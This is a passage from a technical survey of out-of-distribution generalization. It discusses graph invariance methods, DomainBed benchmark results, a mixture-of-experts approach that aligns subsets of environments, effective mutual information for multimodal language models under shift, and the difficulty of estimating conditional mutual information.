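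CIA needs environment labels, which graph datasets often lack. A second version, CIA-LRA, aligns only nearby nodes of the same class. It gives more weight to pairs whose neighbours from other classes differ, since the misleading features of such pairs tend to differ too. It gives less weight to pairs with different shares of same-class neighbours. The table shows average test accuracy over six splits per column for an attention network (GAT) and a convolutional network (GCN). Only the GAT can adjust its mixing.

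| Method | GAT, covariate shift | GAT, concept shift | GCN, covariate shift | GCN, concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.7% | 59.6% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| IRM | 57.6% | 59.5% | 57.1% | 60.8% |
| VREx | 58.5% | 59.8% | 57.6% | 61.0% |
| CIA | 59.7% | 60.9% | 58.4% | 61.8% |
| CIA-LRA | 61.9% | 63.0% | 59.8% | 65.3% |

IRM and VREx barely differ from ordinary training, as expected from the theorem. The larger averages for CIA-LRA come largely from small or synthetic datasets. On the arXiv splits, it beat ordinary training by between 0.2 and 1.4 points. Strong alignment can also reduce accuracy. In a synthetic task with four classes, a large penalty reduced CIA's accuracy to chance after about 50 passes through the data, because the useful features collapsed along with the misleading ones.

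In these tests, EERM ran out of memory on arXiv and was less accurate than ordinary training on 12 of the other 16 splits. Four of the 16 EERM results come from an earlier benchmark paper. The poor accuracy conflicts with EERM's original results, though the splits and networks differ. When Wang and colleagues replaced the variance term in EERM with CIA, average accuracy rose from 47.3% to 57.3% on one pair of splits and from 57.8% to 62.4% on another. Plain CIA, which uses the benchmark's real environments instead of edited graphs, did better still, so EERM's edited graphs may also be a weakness.

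*Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) addresses the classification of whole graphs, such as molecules. The method extracts a subgraph from each input and maximises the information that subgraphs from the same class share, without using environment labels. The theory covers the case where the stable part of the graph contains everything relevant to the label, so a representation that recovers it is both invariant and sufficient. It also covers the case where the label influences the unstable part too, as it influences colour in Coloured MNIST, and an invariant representation has to lose information. Chen and colleagues report gains of up to 10% over existing methods across 16 synthetic and real datasets.

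### Image benchmarks since DomainBed

DomainBed is a collection of image datasets with a common test procedure. Researchers train a model on all environments but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each environment. The stricter of its two common rules for choosing settings allows only held-out images from the training environments to be used. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) recount in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed in 2020 and found that ordinary training could outperform most earlier methods while being easier to tune.

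More recent comparisons broadly agree. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) lists these test accuracies for ResNet-50, a standard image network, under the stricter rule. The environments are drawing styles in PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, and camera locations in TerraIncognita.

| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
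|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.8% | 66.6% | 47.2% | 41.6% |
| IRM | 81.1% | 58.2% | 38.7% | 30.6% |
| DANN | 79.4% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 31.6% |
| CORAL | 83.5% | 66.0% | 43.8% | 39.2% |
| Fishr | 85.5% | 68.6% | 47.4% | 41.7% |

CORAL aligns the means and covariances of the representation across environments, and Fishr aligns the variances of the gradients. Only Fishr does better than ordinary training, by one point on average. But on VLCS, a dataset of photographs from four collections, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists higher scores for IRM (78.5%), DANN (78.6%) and CORAL (78.8%) than for ordinary training (77.5%).

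Rerunning an experiment can change the result by more than these differences between methods. On TerraIncognita, CORAL scored 47.6% in the benchmark's own results and ordinary training scored 46.1%. When *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran both, CORAL scored 41.6% and ordinary training 49.0%.

Some approaches do better than ordinary training without requiring an invariant representation. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) describes two that combine 18 trained networks by averaging either their weights or their predictions, and calls CORAL the strongest of the invariance methods. Work on invariant and causal representations also still reports gains. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* gives average improvements of 2.1 points on PACS, 4.2 on VLCS and 3.1 on OfficeHome with a fixed pretrained network. With the network fixed, ordinary training reaches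 only 62.2% on PACS, compared with 83.8% for a fully trained ResNet-50, so these gains may not carry over to fully trained networks.

Pretraining also affects how well a network performs in a new environment. Teterwak and colleagues studied models that start from CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space. Before any further training, they measured how closely each test image matched a caption with its correct label, such as "a photo of a dog". After training, accuracy was nearly perfect for images with a close match and could be almost zero for those with a poor one. Whether a similar-looking image appeared in a set of 400 million pretraining images was a much weaker predictor. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly preserve what pretraining provided and learn few new features that transfer. A high score in a new environment is therefore weak evidence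 that the training objective made the representation invariant.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the DomainBed comparison for models that combine video, sound, text or sensor readings. They trained 7,402 networks and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ordinary training. That fits sentiment analysis, where the best method raised accuracy from 65.6% to 66.6%, but understates the gain in diagnosing motor faults, from 69.9% to 78.2%. No method was reliably good, and the one with the highest accuracy on kitchen videos with sound came last on motor faults, below ordinary training. Models trained directly on the test environment reached 99.9% on motor faults, so most of the error there came from the shift.

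### Invariance shared by subsets of environments

Nguyen and colleagues argue that one reason for these modest results is that methods demand the same invariance from every environment. By invariance they mean separation, so that z has the same distribution given the label in each environment. Their objective is

I(z;y) − λ × (sum of I(z;e|y) over all pairs of environments)

Each new environment adds pairs whose penalties cannot be negative, so the maximum of the objective cannot rise. If the penalties are zero at the optimum, the objective equals I(z;y) there, which gives the theorem's conclusion that adding environments cannot increase the label information in the representation.

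This holds if I(z;y) always refers to the same distribution. If the data used to measure I(z;y) also includes the new environments, I(z;y) can rise. Suppose a feature in the X-ray determines the diagnosis at every hospital. With two hospitals where 1.2% of patients have pneumonia, I(z;y) is 0.065 nats. Adding a third hospital of the same size, where 34.2% of patients have pneumonia, raises it to 0.371 nats.

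Losing label information can also help. In the shape-and-colour example, requiring separation across both training environments instead of one removes the colour. This reduces the label information in the pooled training data from 0.339 nats to 0.131, but also reduces the test error. The loss is harmful when the discarded features would still have predicted the label in the new environment.

To keep such features, Nguyen and colleagues use a mixture of experts, in which several small networks process each image and a router sets the weight of each one. Each expert mainly aligns the environments and classes for which the router uses it. In the proof that motivates this design, the label equals x₁ in two environments and x₂ in two others, and the remaining feature is noise. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a single representation satisfying separation must drop one of the features. However,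 if both features take the values −1 and 1 and the noise is a fair coin, the sum x₁ + x₂ satisfies separation in all four environments and keeps all 0.347 nats of information that the two features contain about the label when the environment is unknown. Separate experts can improve on the sum only if the input reveals which pair of environments it comes from, as the style of a drawing might.

On the four DomainBed datasets in the table above, the method averaged 66.2%. Ordinary training of the same base network averaged 61.9%, and the best earlier mixture of experts 64.2%. Controls with an identical architecture on PACS help to locate the gain:

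| Training objective | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| No alignment | 89.1% |
| All environments aligned | 87.1% |
| Random subsets aligned | 87.0% |
| Subsets chosen by the router | 89.0% |
| Full method | 90.9% |

Aligning everything lowered the score by two points. Choosing subsets with the router prevented that drop but didn't improve the score until extra terms made the router's choices confident and balanced. Those terms were not enough by themselves, since the full method without alignment scored 86.9%.

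Nguyen and colleagues also varied the strength of the alignment penalty on one PACS split. Accuracy was 89.2% without the penalty, peaked at 91.7% with a weight of 0.01, and fell to 16.1% with a weight of 10, where chance is about 14% for the seven classes. At that weight, a classifier could barely identify either the environment or the object from the representation.

Another experiment increased the number of training environments from 3 to 17 while keeping the total number of images fixed. The images were digits with varying rotation and colour, and colour was uninformative at test time. As environments were added, accuracy with the weakest CORAL penalty peaked at 72.0% and ended at 69.4%. With the strongest penalty, it peaked at 67.7% and ended at 59.8%. The mixture of experts peaked at 75.3%, about the 75% ceiling set by label noise, and ended at 73.5%. The larger decline under stronger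 penalties supports the argument that alignment can reduce accuracy. But the experiment did not include ordinary training for comparison, so we cannot tell how much of the smaller declines came from having fewer images per environment.

### Effective mutual information in multimodal language models

Multimodal language models answer questions about images in free text, so there is no short list of labels on which to calculate an error. Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, propose effective mutual information (EMI) as a measure of performance:

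EMI = I(query; model's response) − I(query; reference response)

The query consists of the image and the question. The second term corrects for differences between subjects. Medical answers, for example, may use a narrower vocabulary than general ones, which would lower the mutual information even for a perfect model.

EMI measures how strongly responses depend on queries, not whether they are correct. A model that answers every yes-or-no question incorrectly has an EMI of zero, the same as a perfect model, because its responses contain as much information about the queries as the references do. Oh and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the model is close to the reference distribution. They prove that EMI differs from a measure of preference for the model's responses by at most δ + 4.4δ^(1/8), where δ bounds the KL divergence between the two distributions. Even for δ = 0.01,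 this allows a difference of 2.5 nats.

The main result bounds the fall in EMI from familiar to shifted data. If the relation between images and questions and the distribution of reference responses given a query both stay the same, then

fall in EMI ≤ H × (√JSD(images) + √JSD(questions)) + 8Δ^(1/4)

The two Jensen–Shannon divergences compare the familiar data with the shifted data. H is the largest value, over all queries, of the reference response's entropy plus the model response's entropy. Δ bounds the distance between the overall distributions of the model's responses and the reference responses, summed over both datasets. A more general version adds terms for concept shift and for changes in the relation between images and questions.

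The last term makes the bound loose. With Δ = 0.01, that term is 2.5 nats even if the inputs do not change. For yes-or-no questions, EMI cannot fall by more than 1.39 nats, so the bound would be uninformative.

Oh and colleagues tested the simpler bound on four versions of LLaVA, an open multimodal model, under 61 shifts. The 34 synthetic shifts combined blur or frost in the image with typos or replaced words in the question. The 27 natural shifts combined more varied photographs with translations of the questions into six languages. They compared EMI with the win rate, the share of questions on which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the reference. Across the four models, the rank correlation ranged from 0.65 to 0.79 for synthetic shifts and from 0.46 to 0.72 for natural ones. The correlation between the fall in EMI and its estimated bound was 0.75 for synthetic shifts and 0.57 for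 natural ones.

EMI therefore tracks the judge's preferences fairly well, and it takes less compute. The correlation with the bound is weaker evidence for the theorem, because it would be the same if every bound were multiplied by ten, or scaled down until the theorem failed. More blur also increases both the distance between the image distributions and the damage to the answers, so almost any measure of severity would correlate with the fall in EMI. The natural shifts are a harder test, and the bound accounts for about a third of the variance in them.

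### Estimating conditional mutual information

Computing EMI requires estimating the mutual information between images and long texts. Oh and colleagues use CLUB, a neural estimator designed to give an upper bound. EMI is the difference between two such estimates, so it can be too high or too low even if both are upper bounds. However, Oh and colleagues reached the same conclusions with 23 alternative implementations.

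The information loss I(x;y|z) has a similar problem. It equals H(y|z) − H(y|x), and a classifier's expected cross-entropy is only an upper bound on the entropy it approximates, so the difference between two cross-entropies is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the loss. Suppose the best classifiers a researcher can train reach 0.45 nats from z and 0.40 from x, a difference of 0.05. If the classifier on z could not be improved but the true H(y|x) were 0.10, the loss would be 0.35 nats.

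Counting how often each label occurs with each input doesn't work for estimating H(y|x) on photographs, since hardly any two are identical. Each image appears with a single label, so the estimate of H(y|x) is zero and the estimated loss equals H(y|z). For the shape-only encoder on pictures from Coloured MNIST, the estimated loss would be 0.562 nats on the pooled training data, while the true loss is 0.208 nats.

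The invariance measure I(y;e|z) doesn't involve x, but z usually has many dimensions too. If z has ten and we split each into a high and a low half, we get 1,024 cells. Even if z is exactly invariant, chance differences between two environments make the estimate positive. With two labels, it averages about the number of cells divided by twice the number of examples, which is 0.010 nats for 50,000 examples. That is as large as the true value for colour in the original Coloured MNIST. The encoders that Federici and colleagues trained on those images output 64 numbers, so the same split would give 1.8 × 10¹⁹ cells, almost all of them empty. A neural estimator avoids empty cells by assuming that similar values of z have similar label probabilities, so its result depends on the network and its training as well as on the data.

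Comparing two encoders in one environment is easier because the unknown H(y|x) cancels, so the difference between their information losses equals the difference between their values of H(y|z). A researcher with labelled test data can approximate this difference by fitting a new classifier to each encoder's representation. In the shape-and-colour example, H(y|z) at test is 0.562 nats for the shape and 0.325 nats for the colour, so the shape-only encoder loses 0.237 nats more.

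### Why higher accuracy does not show that a bound is tight

A bound is tight when it equals the error, and accuracy alone does not determine either value. For deterministic encoders, the error splits exactly into information loss and latent error, whether the model is good or bad. The bound is equally tight for the colour-only model, which has 10% test accuracy, and the shape-only model, which has 75%.

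For other bounds, accuracy can improve while the bound remains far above the error. EERM's rise in accuracy from 41.5% to 44.9% on the newest arXiv papers is compatible with a bound that exceeds the error by 0.1 nats or by 10 nats. Accuracy can also be the same when the error differs, as with the colour-only model and the model with both features.

A method may also raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the shift. Nguyen and colleagues tested their mixture of experts on wildlife photographs after training it on images from 243 cameras. On new cameras, its average F1 score across species was 33.2, compared with 26.7 for an earlier mixture of experts. On new photographs from the training cameras, the scores were 51.1 and 47.3. The improvement was therefore 3.8 points when the camera had not changed, more than half of the 6.5-point improvement on new cameras.
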